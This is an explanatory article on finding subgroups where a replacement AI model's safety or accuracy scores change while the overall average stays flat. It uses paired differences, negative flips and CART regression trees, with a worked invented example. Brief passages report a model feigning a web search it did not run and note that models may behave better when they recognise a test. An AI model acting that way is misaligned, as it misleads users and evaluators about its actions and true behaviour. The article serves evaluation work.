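# Using decision trees to find where a new AI model gets better or worse when its overall safety score barely moves

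## How an overall score can stay flat while some groups change

Before an AI developer replaces one model with another, it usually runs both on a fixed set of test prompts, grades the responses and compares the averages. This comparison takes few resources and is easy to report, but the average can barely move even when results change sharply for particular kinds of request or particular users. Developers can look for those changes, without deciding beforehand where they are, by using recursive partitioning, a statistical method that divides data into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions.

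A recent example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports results on "challenging prompts" in eight categories of disallowed content. These prompts are conversations representative of difficult examples from real use. Each score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies, so higher is better. The last column below gives the change in error. Error is the share of responses graded unsafe (or, on other kinds of test, wrong), so lower is better.

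| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.940 | 0.934 | +0.006 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.000 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.962 | −0.037 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 0.982 | +0.018 |
| Self-harm | 0.917 | 0.945 | −0.028 |
| Gore | 0.800 | 0.708 | +0.092 |
| Sexual | 0.944 | 0.948 | −0.004 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.938 | 0.973 | −0.035 |
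| Unweighted mean | 0.931 | 0.930 | +0.0015 |

OpenAI publishes no mean for this table, so the one in the bottom row was calculated separately. It weights every category equally because the card gives no category sizes. This mean barely changed between the two models, even though the error rate on gore rose from 20% to 29% and the error rates on extremism and on sexual content involving minors fell by about half.

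OpenAI's interpretation is more cautious. It describes the GPT-5.6 models as similar to earlier ones except on gore. The caution looks justified, because the changes may amount to only a few responses. The smallest prompt set that could produce all the gore scores OpenAI lists for these two models and five others has 65 prompts. In a set of that size, the fall from 0.800 to 0.708 is a net six responses. The same calculation for extremism gives 53 prompts and a gain of two responses. These are inferences from rounded figures, and the real sets may be larger. A six-response drop in Sol would be weak evidence of a change by itself, but the two smaller models in the family, Terra and Luna, scored even lower on gore (0.600 and 0.585), which makes the drop harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the card, compares a revised Sol with a different predecessor. In that comparison,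 the extremism score fell from 0.943 to 0.906, exactly as much as it had risen in July, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference.

Sol already has a successor, Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra performed on par with or better than Sol across all safety evaluations. This comparison covers whole test categories, and opposing changes within a category can cancel out, just as they can in an overall mean.

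### The arithmetic of a flat total

Suppose both models answer the same N test inputs, and every response scores 1 for an error and 0 if it is acceptable. The paired difference for an input is the new model's error minus the old model's error:

dᵢ = eᵢ(new) − eᵢ(old)

Each paired difference is +1 if only the new model errs (a worsened pair), −1 if only the old model errs (an improved pair), and 0 if both models err or both succeed. The average of all N paired differences, D, equals the new model's pooled error rate minus the old model's.

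Now divide the inputs into segments. A segment is a group of users or inputs that share recorded attributes, such as non-English conversations of six or more turns, and here each input must belong to exactly one. If segment k holds Nₖ inputs and its average paired difference is Dₖ, then its paired differences add up to NₖDₖ. Adding these sums over all m segments and dividing by N gives

D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + wₘDₘ, where wₖ = Nₖ/N

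The change in the overall score is the sum of each segment's change in score multiplied by its share of the inputs. This is an identity, so it holds however the inputs are divided and requires no assumptions about the data.

The change in the overall error rate depends on both the change within each category and that category's share of the prompts. In the table above, each category makes up one eighth of the prompts. If gore made up 2% and the other seven categories split the rest equally, the overall error rate would fall by 0.9 percentage points. With gore at 25%, the same two models would show a rise of 1.4 points. OpenAI warns that error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent average traffic, which it forecasts separately from simulated conversations.

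The identity also shows why a D close to zero is hard to interpret. Every Dₖ may be close to zero, with the models behaving alike. Positive and negative terms may cancel, as they do in OpenAI's table, where error rates rose by a combined 0.116 in three categories and fell by a combined 0.104 in four. Or a large change may be confined to a small segment. If errors rise by 30 points among 1% of the inputs, the pooled rate moves by 0.3 points, which most readers would attribute to noise.

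Gains in some groups often offset losses in others, at least on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, repeating each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall but lower in physics. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall but lower in law. The drop in law is less certain, because the number of questions on which Qwen got worse was no larger than the number Cacioli got by randomly shuffling the version labels.

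Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied much stronger models, including the same step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a question as changed only if its success rate shifted by at least 20 points and the shift passed a significance test. They compared three upgrade paths on three benchmarks, and all nine comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, Sol's accuracy was 1.4 points higher than GPT-5.5's, with 7.6% of questions reliably better and 4.4% reliably worse. By subject, medicine gained 6.2 points over 57 questions, science lost 0.5 over 180, and law lost 6.0 over six, which is far too few to support a conclusion. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which these models' scores could still change, so their percentages can't be assumed to apply to other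 workloads.

### Counting flips

Researchers have counted worsened pairs for some years under the name "negative flips". *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on image classifiers, defined a negative flip as an input that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such inputs in the test set. In one of the paper's examples, two copies of the same network, ResNet-152, trained from different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other causes negative flips on about 5.2% of the images and corrects errors on as many.

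In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to updates of language models. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but the negative flip rate was 10.27%. Since the change in accuracy is the improved share minus the worsened share, about 10.44% of the inputs must have improved. They also found more negative flips where the two versions were closer in accuracy, so a flat score does not show that little has changed.

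Published rates are not always comparable because their denominators can differ. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge whether search results are relevant, includes an upgrade from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5. The newer model was better overall but got wrong 5.7% of the inputs that the older model had judged correctly. The same errors would be a smaller percentage of all inputs.

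A flip rate doesn't show where the flips occur, whichever denominator is used. A rate of 4% could mean that four in every hundred inputs flipped in every group, or that the product got much worse for one group of users while everyone else hardly noticed a change. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) found on six benchmarks that difficulty and low confidence in the old model only partly explained the flips, and explained them less well as the tasks got harder. No other signal they tried was the best predictor of flips across all tasks and updates.

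Individual flips are also noisy. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per model at random from their 50, they saw 175 apparent losses across the nine comparisons, but only 87 were on questions that had reliably got worse. Once someone has found the right segment, averaging over it helps, because accidental flips go in both directions and tend to cancel, while a real change remains.

### Finding the segment with a decision tree

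A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines what comes next. All the data start in one group, called the root. The first question divides them in two, and each part may be divided again by another question. Each question is called a split, and a group that isn't divided further is called a leaf.

Imagine a developer has recorded the language and number of turns for each of 1,000 test conversations. The old and new models have both answered all of them, with 38 worsened pairs and 38 improved pairs, so the pooled change is zero. The decision tree first splits the conversations by whether they are in English. The 700 English conversations form one leaf. The tree then splits the other 300 by whether they have six or more turns, which produces two more leaves.

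| Leaf | Inputs | Worsened | Improved | Change in error | Share × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 700 | 14 | 28 | −0.02 | −0.014 |
| Non-English, under six turns | 200 | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Non-English, six or more turns | 100 | 18 | 4 | +0.14 | +0.014 |
| All | 1,000 | 38 | 38 | | 0.000 |

The new model makes 14 more errors per hundred in long non-English conversations, but a small improvement across the large English group exactly offsets this in the overall score. A breakdown by language alone would have shown non-English conversations getting worse by 4.7 points, but not that the entire net increase in errors came from the long ones.

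Trees of this kind are standard tools outside AI too. In *Associations between ambient air pollutant mixtures and pediatric asthma emergency department visits*, each leaf is a particular mixture of pollutants, defined by the path of splits from the root. The leaves together cover all the data without overlap, as the share-times-change identity requires. *Regression tree construction by bootstrap*, which applies trees to Austrian health data, gives two general facts: a leaf's value is the average outcome of its members, and a tree with m leaves has m − 1 splits. The three leaves above therefore need two splits.

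A tree used to compare models should predict the paired difference, which is how much the score on each input changes when the new model replaces the old one. A tree that predicts the new model's errors would also pick out inputs that the old model handled just as badly. Those inputs may well deserve attention, but the replacement did not cause the errors. An algorithm chooses the tree's questions from many candidates because they separate large changes from small ones, so the size of a change needs to be measured on separate data.

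### Why this is not Simpson's paradox

A flat overall score that hides changes within groups is related to Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population vanishes or reverses within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces the numbers from Simpson's 1951 paper. Half the patients recovered whether they were treated (20 of 40) or not (6 of 12). But treated patients did better among both men (8 of 13 recovered, against 4 of 7 untreated) and women (12 of 27, against 2 of 5). The treatment appears to have no effect overall because most treated patients were women, who recovered less often with or without treatment, while most untreated patients were men.

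The two sides of that comparison have different shares of each segment. The identity for paired differences uses one set of shares because both models answer the same inputs, so if every segment gets worse, the total must too. The encyclopedia gives a theorem that a reversal cannot occur when group membership is uncorrelated with treatment. Changes can cancel only if some segments improve while others get worse, whereas Simpson's paradox can appear when all segments move in the same direction.

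A change in the mix of conversations can mislead a developer who compares live traffic from before and after a switch to a new model. Suppose the old model had error rates of 2% on short conversations and 10% on long ones, and short ones made up 80% of traffic. Its overall error rate was 3.6%. The new model lowers the two rates to 1.5% and 8%, but half of the conversations in its first month are long, so the overall rate rises to 4.75%. The new model looks worse overall even though it is better on both kinds of conversation. Running both models on the same fixed set of inputs removes the problem, as long as every input is counted for both. If the test software drops the inputs on which one model timed out from that model's results only, the two sets of results no longer have the same mix.

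## Assembling paired results for the old and the new model

Giving both models the same inputs keeps the mix of conversations equal and makes the comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains this with two exams. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the gap may only mean that last year's questions were easier. The same gap on a single exam is better evidence that one model is stronger. Models with similar overall scores also tend to fail the same questions, so subtracting their scores question by question removes much of the variation caused by difficulty.

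The variance of the paired difference measures this gain in precision. Let b be the share of worsened pairs and c the share of improved pairs, so that the mean is D = b − c. Squaring a paired difference gives 1 for a flip in either direction and 0 otherwise, so the mean square is b + c. A variance is the mean square minus the squared mean:

Var(d) = b + c − D²

For n independent inputs, the standard error of D is √(Var(d)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that.

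If each model answered a separate set of n inputs, the variance would instead be p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), where p and q are the two error rates. Kotawala (2026) compared the two designs for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. In the median case, the unpaired design needed 2.15 times as many questions to detect the same gap. The advantage of pairing grows as the two models make errors on the same inputs more often.

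### A running example

The calculations from here on use one invented example. A developer has 12,000 conversations, each from a different user, with one response to each from the old model and one from the new model. All the figures are expected values, and a real sample would vary around them. English accounts for 80% of the conversations. In every language, 25% of conversations have six or more turns and 20% are about medicine.

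| Group | Share | Inputs | Old error | New error | Worsened | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English, six or more turns | 5% | 600 | 4% | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| Non-English, under six turns | 15% | 1,800 | 3% | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| English, medical | 16% | 1,920 | 6.5% | 4% | 2% | 4.5% |
| English, other | 64% | 7,680 | 3% | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| All | 100% | 12,000 | 3.61% | 3.61% | 2.005% | 2.005% |

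The changes in the first and third groups cancel exactly. The pooled variance is 0.02005 + 0.02005 − 0 = 0.0401, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.0401/12,000), or 0.36 percentage points. If the two models were tested on separate conversations, the margin would be 0.47 points. The developer would correctly report no overall change, with a margin of 0.36 points.

Even in the two unchanged groups, 3% of the pairs flip by chance. These make up about 284 of the 481 flips in the data. The first group has only 60 worsened pairs.

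### Curated prompts and replayed conversations

The inputs can come from a curated set of hard prompts or from real conversations. OpenAI, for example, selected its challenging prompts because earlier models had responded badly to them. Such a set yields many errors from few prompts, which helps when a behavior is rare or severe. However, it overrepresents the known weaknesses of older models and may contain few prompts on which only the new model fails.

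OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes an alternative called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each sampled message. The new model then writes the next response. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior, while graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. After release, the same graders run on real traffic, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

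The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they gave no prediction because no model had responded to them unsafely. With smaller changes included, the simulation's lead was much narrower, with 20 of 27 cases correct compared with 16 for the challenging prompts.

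Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but for GPT-5.4 the simulation did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses to 1.7, but the rate roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

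Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They isolated this effect by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and comparing the results with its real traffic. Without these differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

For each replayed conversation, it is safer to generate both models' responses in the same environment than to reuse the old model's logged response. Reusing it would save money, but the logged response came from the real product and the new one from a simulation, so the paired difference would include any effect of that difference in setting. Even in a shared simulation, the comparison will miss a change in a behavior that the simulation suppresses in both models.

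Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses for coding agents, and asked a classifier to tell the real continuation of a task from the simulated one. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only connections, the classifier mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these resources.

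Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. If a new model recognizes tests more often than the old one and behaves better when it recognizes one, a conventional test will overstate its improvement.

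Replay also helps with finding segments because the conversations keep their real attributes and proportions. But it can't reveal a segment that is missing from the sample. OpenAI's study left out business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files and users who don't let their data be used to improve models. The method also can't measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so a developer still needs curated prompts for those. Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. The average error factor was 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic.

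### More runs or more inputs

A developer with a fixed budget can run the models several times on each input to find individual inputs whose results changed, or once on more inputs to measure the average change in a segment.

Xu and Wu ran each model 50 times per question to detect individual changes. Across their nine comparisons, they found 457 reliable changes, of which 255 were improvements and 202 were regressions. To check for false alarms, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and in every comparison at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes. When they repeated the analysis with one response per model to each question, they detected none of the 457, because their significance test gives a p-value of 1 for a single pair of responses, even when one is right and the other wrong.

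A segment's average change needs less repetition, because it combines many inputs. If each model answers each of n inputs R times, the variance of the measured change is

Var(D) = (B + W/R)/n

B is the variance between inputs in the true change, and W is the random variation between runs, averaged over inputs. More runs per input reduce only the W term, while more inputs reduce both terms.

Published estimates of how much repeated runs help seem to disagree. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. They calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Wang found much larger gains on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest gap that a typical unpaired comparison can detect there is 11 points. Pairing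 lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging over repeated runs lowers it further, to between 2 and 4.

The two studies disagree mainly because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues studied single models' scores, which depend mostly on how hard the problems are. Wang studied differences between models' scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of difficulty, so random variation between runs makes up more of what remains. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, which makes responses less random.

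Cost matters too. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs as

R* = √((W/B) × (cost of a new input / cost of a run))

On their benchmark, repetition became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. The threshold can be much lower for paired differences. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang estimates that W is more than four times B for typical pairs of models, so repetition could be worthwhile even if a new problem cost only a quarter as much as a run.

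Replayed conversations cost almost nothing beyond the runs and the grading, so running each of many conversations once is usually a better use of the budget than repeated runs on fewer. Repetition makes sense when experts must write each prompt, or when a rare segment has no more conversations to sample. On a multiple-choice benchmark where questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise spends its budget first on more questions and then, once those run out, on different wordings of the prompt.

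A developer who isn't sure how noisy the responses are can run part of the data two or three times and estimate W and B from those runs. Repeated runs of one input still count as one input, so the developer should average them into a single paired difference. That average can fall anywhere between −1 and +1, so the developer has to estimate its variance from the data instead of using b + c − D². When Zhou and colleagues treated every run as a separate problem, their intervals were about half the width needed to predict performance on new problems.

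### Choosing attributes

A tree can only split on recorded attributes. Useful ones include the language of the user's messages, the topic of the request, the number of turns so far, the product, and the tools available to the model. The user's age or circumstances may also be useful where privacy rules allow them. Each extra attribute makes the search more likely to pick out a group that differs only by luck, so there should be a plausible reason for including it.

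Every attribute must be known before either model responds. For example, the number of turns up to the sampled message qualifies, but the final length of the original conversation does not, because it partly depends on how well the old model responded. Similarly, a classifier that assigns topics should read the conversation only up to the user's last message.

An attribute derived from a model's output contains part of the result the tree is meant to predict. Suppose the developer in the running example records whether the old model erred on each input. The old model erred on 433 inputs, and the new model errs on only 193 of these, an apparent improvement of 55 points. On the other 11,567 inputs, the error rate rises from zero to 2%. A tree would almost certainly choose this split first, but the split wouldn't show which users or requests are affected. It would produce a 50-point "improvement"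 even in the groups where nothing changed, because a model that happened to err on an input will often not err on it the next time.

Less obvious leaks include response length, refusals, disclaimers, a user's complaint about the logged response, and a difficulty rating based on how often the old model failed. All of these come from the output. Labels that come with a benchmark avoid this problem as long as they don't depend on the results being compared. Using such labels, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1 points more accurate than GPT-5.5 on easy SuperGPQA questions and 1.0 point less accurate on hard ones.

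### Grading the responses

How an error is defined can determine whether the two models' scores differ. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, Xu and Wu found that Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but only 0.04 points lower when the scorer tolerated small differences in format. The strict result matters to a company whose software has to parse the responses, and the tolerant result to someone who only reads them. The developer should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results and apply it to both models.

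Graders may also need information about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A grader model rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7, once without information about the user and once with a profile written by a professional in the field. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the average rating of the same responses from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). In one case, a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia asks how to lose weight. The response recommends that she weigh herself once or twice a week and mentions eating disorders only at the end.

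The prompts in that experiment contained nothing about the user, so the grader without profiles gave the same scores to every group. GPT-5's financial advice, for example, averaged 5.04 at every level of vulnerability. When the grader had profiles, the averages were 5.76 for the least vulnerable users and 3.22 for the most vulnerable. If a new model gave riskier advice only to vulnerable users, a tree using scores from the grader without profiles could not detect it, even with vulnerability recorded as an attribute.

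The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check their grader against human experts. Developers also cannot rely on users to supply the missing context, because adding five facts about the user to the prompt improved the responses for highly vulnerable users but still left a gap of about one point. A developer who gives the grader information about the user should give it the same information for both responses and hide which model wrote them. If the grader is generally harsher toward one group, that will then affect both models' scores, and much of the effect will cancel in the paired difference.

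Ordinary grading mistakes can distort the results too. Suppose a grader catches a share s of true errors and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable responses. If the true error rate is e, the measured rate is se + f(1 − e). When s and f are the same for both models,

measured change = (s − f) × true change

With s at 80% and f at 2%, the 8-point rise in long non-English conversations would appear as 6.2 points, or as 3.8 points if the grader caught only 50% of errors in those languages. The running example assumes perfect grading.

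Differences of this kind are common. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a small grader that chooses the better of two responses and scored its reliability at 0.714 in Hindi and 0.550 in Swahili. In Swahili, swapping the order of the responses changed its choice about half the time. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models grade the same responses in six languages. After allowing for chance agreement, all five graders that could be compared gave less consistent safety verdicts across languages for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, than for violence and other overt harms. Many published evaluations would not reveal such differences. Several studies covered by *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) report one reliability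 figure for all languages or rely on a check done only in English.

If the grader is more accurate on one model's responses than the other's, the measured change can even be in the wrong direction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a grader that was much less accurate on Gemma's answers scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen.

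*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the grader's error rates from a sample of responses labeled by people, then use those rates to estimate the true score. Fiedler warns that error rates estimated on one model's responses may not apply to another's and recommends checking the grader on each model separately. Doing this in every segment would take a lot of labeling. It is less work for people to regrade the flips in a suspicious segment, plus a random sample of its other pairs in case the grader missed some flips. In the running example, the first group has only 72 flips to regrade.

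### Dividing the data

Before looking for segments, the developer divides the pairs at random into three sets. In the running example, the developer uses 6,000 pairs to build the tree (the growing set), 3,000 to remove splits that don't replicate in new data (the pruning set), and 3,000 to measure the change in the remaining leaves (the estimation set). The estimation set must stay unused until that last step. The growing set is the largest because the search has to compare many possible groups.

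All the inputs from one user belong in the same set. One person might send hundreds of similar requests in Portuguese that the new model handles badly. If these requests are spread across all three sets, the tree may pick out Portuguese conversations, and the estimation set will appear to confirm the finding even though both results come from the same person. The developer can prevent this by randomly assigning users, rather than conversations, to the sets. Translations and reworded copies of a prompt should stay together for the same reason.

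Related inputs also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If each user contributes m conversations and the paired differences within a user have correlation r, the variance of the overall change is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the conversations were independent. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, 12,000 conversations carry about as much information as 8,600 independent ones. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole clusters, such as all the conversations from one user, when it calculates a margin of error. Accounting for related inputs can change conclusions. When Kotawala treated questions on the same subject as related, the number of neighboring pairs on a leaderboard with too little data to separate them rose from four to six out of nine.

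### How many pairs a segment needs

A study's power is the probability that it will detect a change of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d)/D²

For long non-English conversations in the running example, Var(d) = 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.08² = 0.1136. Dividing this by 0.08² and multiplying by 7.85, the square of the unrounded sum, gives about 139 pairs. The same calculation gives about 808 pairs for English medical conversations, because the change there is much smaller.

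| Group | Growing set | Pruning set | Estimation set | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English, six or more turns | 300 | 150 | 150 | 139 |
| Non-English, under six turns | 900 | 450 | 450 | no change |
| English, medical | 960 | 480 | 480 | 808 |
| English, other | 3,840 | 1,920 | 1,920 | no change |

The estimation set therefore has just enough data for the first group, with a power of about 83%. For English medical conversations, the power is only about 58%, so the real improvement there could easily fail to reach significance. Both figures assume that the segment is already known, but the tree has to find it first.

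Standard sample-size calculators are easy to misuse with paired data. Kotawala found that three of five common tools and formulas give a sample size per model, which users can easily adjust for pairing in the wrong way, halving the result. In one example, the comparison needed 1,028 pairs, but the mistaken method gave 515.

Rare errors need far more data. Suppose a developer compares separate samples of live traffic before and after a release and wants to detect a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. These rates are close to those that Williams and colleagues measured for harassment in ChatGPT, which were 0.056% for GPT-5.2 and 0.063% for GPT-5.4. Without pairing, the calculation is

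n = 7.85 × (0.0005 × 0.9995 + 0.0007 × 0.9993)/0.0002²

which comes to about 235,000 conversations per model. If both models answered the same conversations and half of the old model's errors recurred in the new one, about 137,000 pairs would be enough.

Finding the same rise in a segment that makes up 5% of traffic would take a random sample 20 times as large, which is about 4.7 million conversations per model without pairing, or 2.7 million pairs. A developer who already suspects a segment can avoid most of the extra conversations by sampling that segment more heavily, then weighting its conversations back to their real share of traffic when calculating the pooled score.

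## Growing a tree on the change in error

A regression tree, which predicts the average outcome in each leaf, can work directly on the 6,000 paired differences in the growing set. The standard way to build such a tree is CART, short for "classification and regression trees", which Leo Breiman and three colleagues set out in a 1984 book. The steps are:

1. Put all the pairs in one group, the root.
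2. List every yes-or-no question that the attributes allow. For the number of turns, these are all the cut points ("two or more?", "three or more?" and so on). For a category such as topic, they are all the ways of sorting the categories into two sets.
3. Discard any question that would leave fewer than a chosen minimum number of pairs on either side.
4. Score each remaining question by how well it separates inputs with different changes in error.
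5. Split the group using the question with the highest score.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 in each new group until no question is left that meets the minimum size.

The resulting tree is deliberately too large, and the developer prunes it later using separate data.

The tree should be a regression tree. A classification tree predicts the most common label in each leaf, and in the running example that label is 0 everywhere. Even among long non-English conversations, 88% of the pairs did not flip, so a classification tree would predict no change there.

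Much of the work on finding groups that respond differently comes from clinical trials, where the problem is harder. A patient usually receives either the drug or the placebo, so nobody observes the drug's effect on that patient. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, therefore changed CART's scoring to estimate each group's effect by comparing treated and untreated members. When both models answer the same input, the developer sees both outcomes and can use ordinary CART. The nearest medical equivalent is a cross-over trial, in which each patient receives both treatments. Seibold, Zeileis and Hothorn (2016), in *Model-based Recursive Partitioning for Subgroup Analyses*, note that such trials can provide individual effects, which researchers can link to patients' attributes. If a developer runs a live test in which each user gets only one of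 the models, the developer needs a method like Athey and Imbens's instead of ordinary CART.

### Two ways to score a split

Suppose a question divides a group of n pairs into a left side with n_L pairs and an average change of D_L, and a right side with n_R pairs and an average change of D_R. CART measures how much the squared error of its predictions falls when it uses the two averages instead of one. Per input, the reduction is

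gain = (n_L/n) × (n_R/n) × (D_L − D_R)²

The gain is large when the two sides changed by very different amounts and neither side is tiny.

Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, propose a second score, which divides the squared difference by its estimated variance:

standardized score = (D_L − D_R)² / (s_L²/n_L + s_R²/n_R)

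Here s_L² and s_R² are the variances of the paired differences on each side. If the two sides do not really differ, the score for a question chosen in advance averages about 1 and exceeds 3.84 one time in twenty. But the tree picks the highest of many scores, which will often exceed 3.84 by chance. *Significance-First Splitting* (Hadjipantelis, Chiang and Nagesh, 2026) describes this weakness in earlier trees that split by significance, which detect differences between groups directly but do not provide valid inference about them.

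If the variance is the same on both sides, the standardized score equals n × gain divided by that variance, so the two scores rank the questions in the same order. They can disagree when most of the flips are on one side, because the standardized score accounts for the noisier average.

Athey and Imbens criticize both approaches for use in trials. A score based on how well the tree fits the outcomes can't distinguish a split that separates different treatment effects from one that separates healthy patients from sick ones. A squared t-statistic, which is essentially the standardized score, avoids this but doesn't favor splits that make outcomes easier to predict. Neither criticism matters much for paired differences, because the outcome the tree fits is already the change.

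A developer who cares only about regressions could instead choose the split that produces the group with the worst average change in error. *Using Recursive Partitioning to Find and Estimate Heterogenous Treatment Effects* (2018) favors this kind of score for clinical trials because it aims to find the groups with the most extreme effects. But small groups have noisier averages, so a sensible minimum leaf size matters more with this score.

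### The first three splits

In the running example, the developer has three candidate questions for the first split. The figures below hold if topic and length are unrelated within each language and the improvement on English medical conversations is the same at every length. Changes are in percentage points, so the gain is in squared percentage points.

| Question | Change if yes | Change if no | Gain | Standardized score |
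|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it non-English? | +2.0 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 12.2 |
| Is it medical? | −1.6 | +0.4 | 0.64 | 6.8 |
| Does it have six or more turns? | +1.2 | −0.4 | 0.48 | 5.9 |

Language wins on both scores. Non-English conversations make up 20% of the data and the two sides differ by 2.5 points, so the gain is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.5² = 1.00. The variance is 0.0521 among the 1,200 non-English pairs and 0.0370 among the 4,800 English pairs, which gives

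standardized score = 0.025² / (0.0521/1,200 + 0.0370/4,800) = 12.2

The algorithm then repeats the search within each side. The next table shows each gain multiplied by the group's share of the growing set, so that gains are comparable across the tree.

| Group | Best question | Change if yes | Change if no | Gain | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English | Does it have six or more turns? | +8.0 | 0.0 | 2.40 | 15.5 |
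| English | Is it medical? | −2.5 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 8.3 |

These three splits recover the four groups in the example. In a real growing set, the tree would keep splitting because random variation always makes another split look useful.

The gains are tiny compared with the total squared error, which is 401 squared points (the pooled variance of 0.0401). The first split removes 0.25% of it, and all three together remove about 1%. Most of the remaining error comes from flips that the recorded attributes can't predict. The tree can still find groups whose average changed, even though it is poor at predicting which individual inputs will flip.

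It is therefore risky to stop as soon as a split gains little. The language split gains less than half as much as the length split that follows it, but the tree needs it to reach the 8-point regression by this route. By default, rpart, a widely used CART package for the programming language R, discards splits that remove less than 1% of the original squared error. With these data, it would return a single group, and the developer might conclude that nothing had changed.

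### How often a tree finds the right groups

Zhang and colleagues designed their methods to find groups in which one prediction model is more or less accurate, and did not compare an old model with a new one. But their algorithm simply averages one number per observation, the model's loss, within groups, so a developer can replace the loss with the paired difference and leave the rest unchanged. The main conditions are still that the inputs are independent and that the developer trained neither model on them. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the trees converge on the true values as the data grow, provided the number of leaves grows slowly enough. The proof requires the loss to be bounded, and the paired difference meets this requirement because it always lies between −1 and +1.

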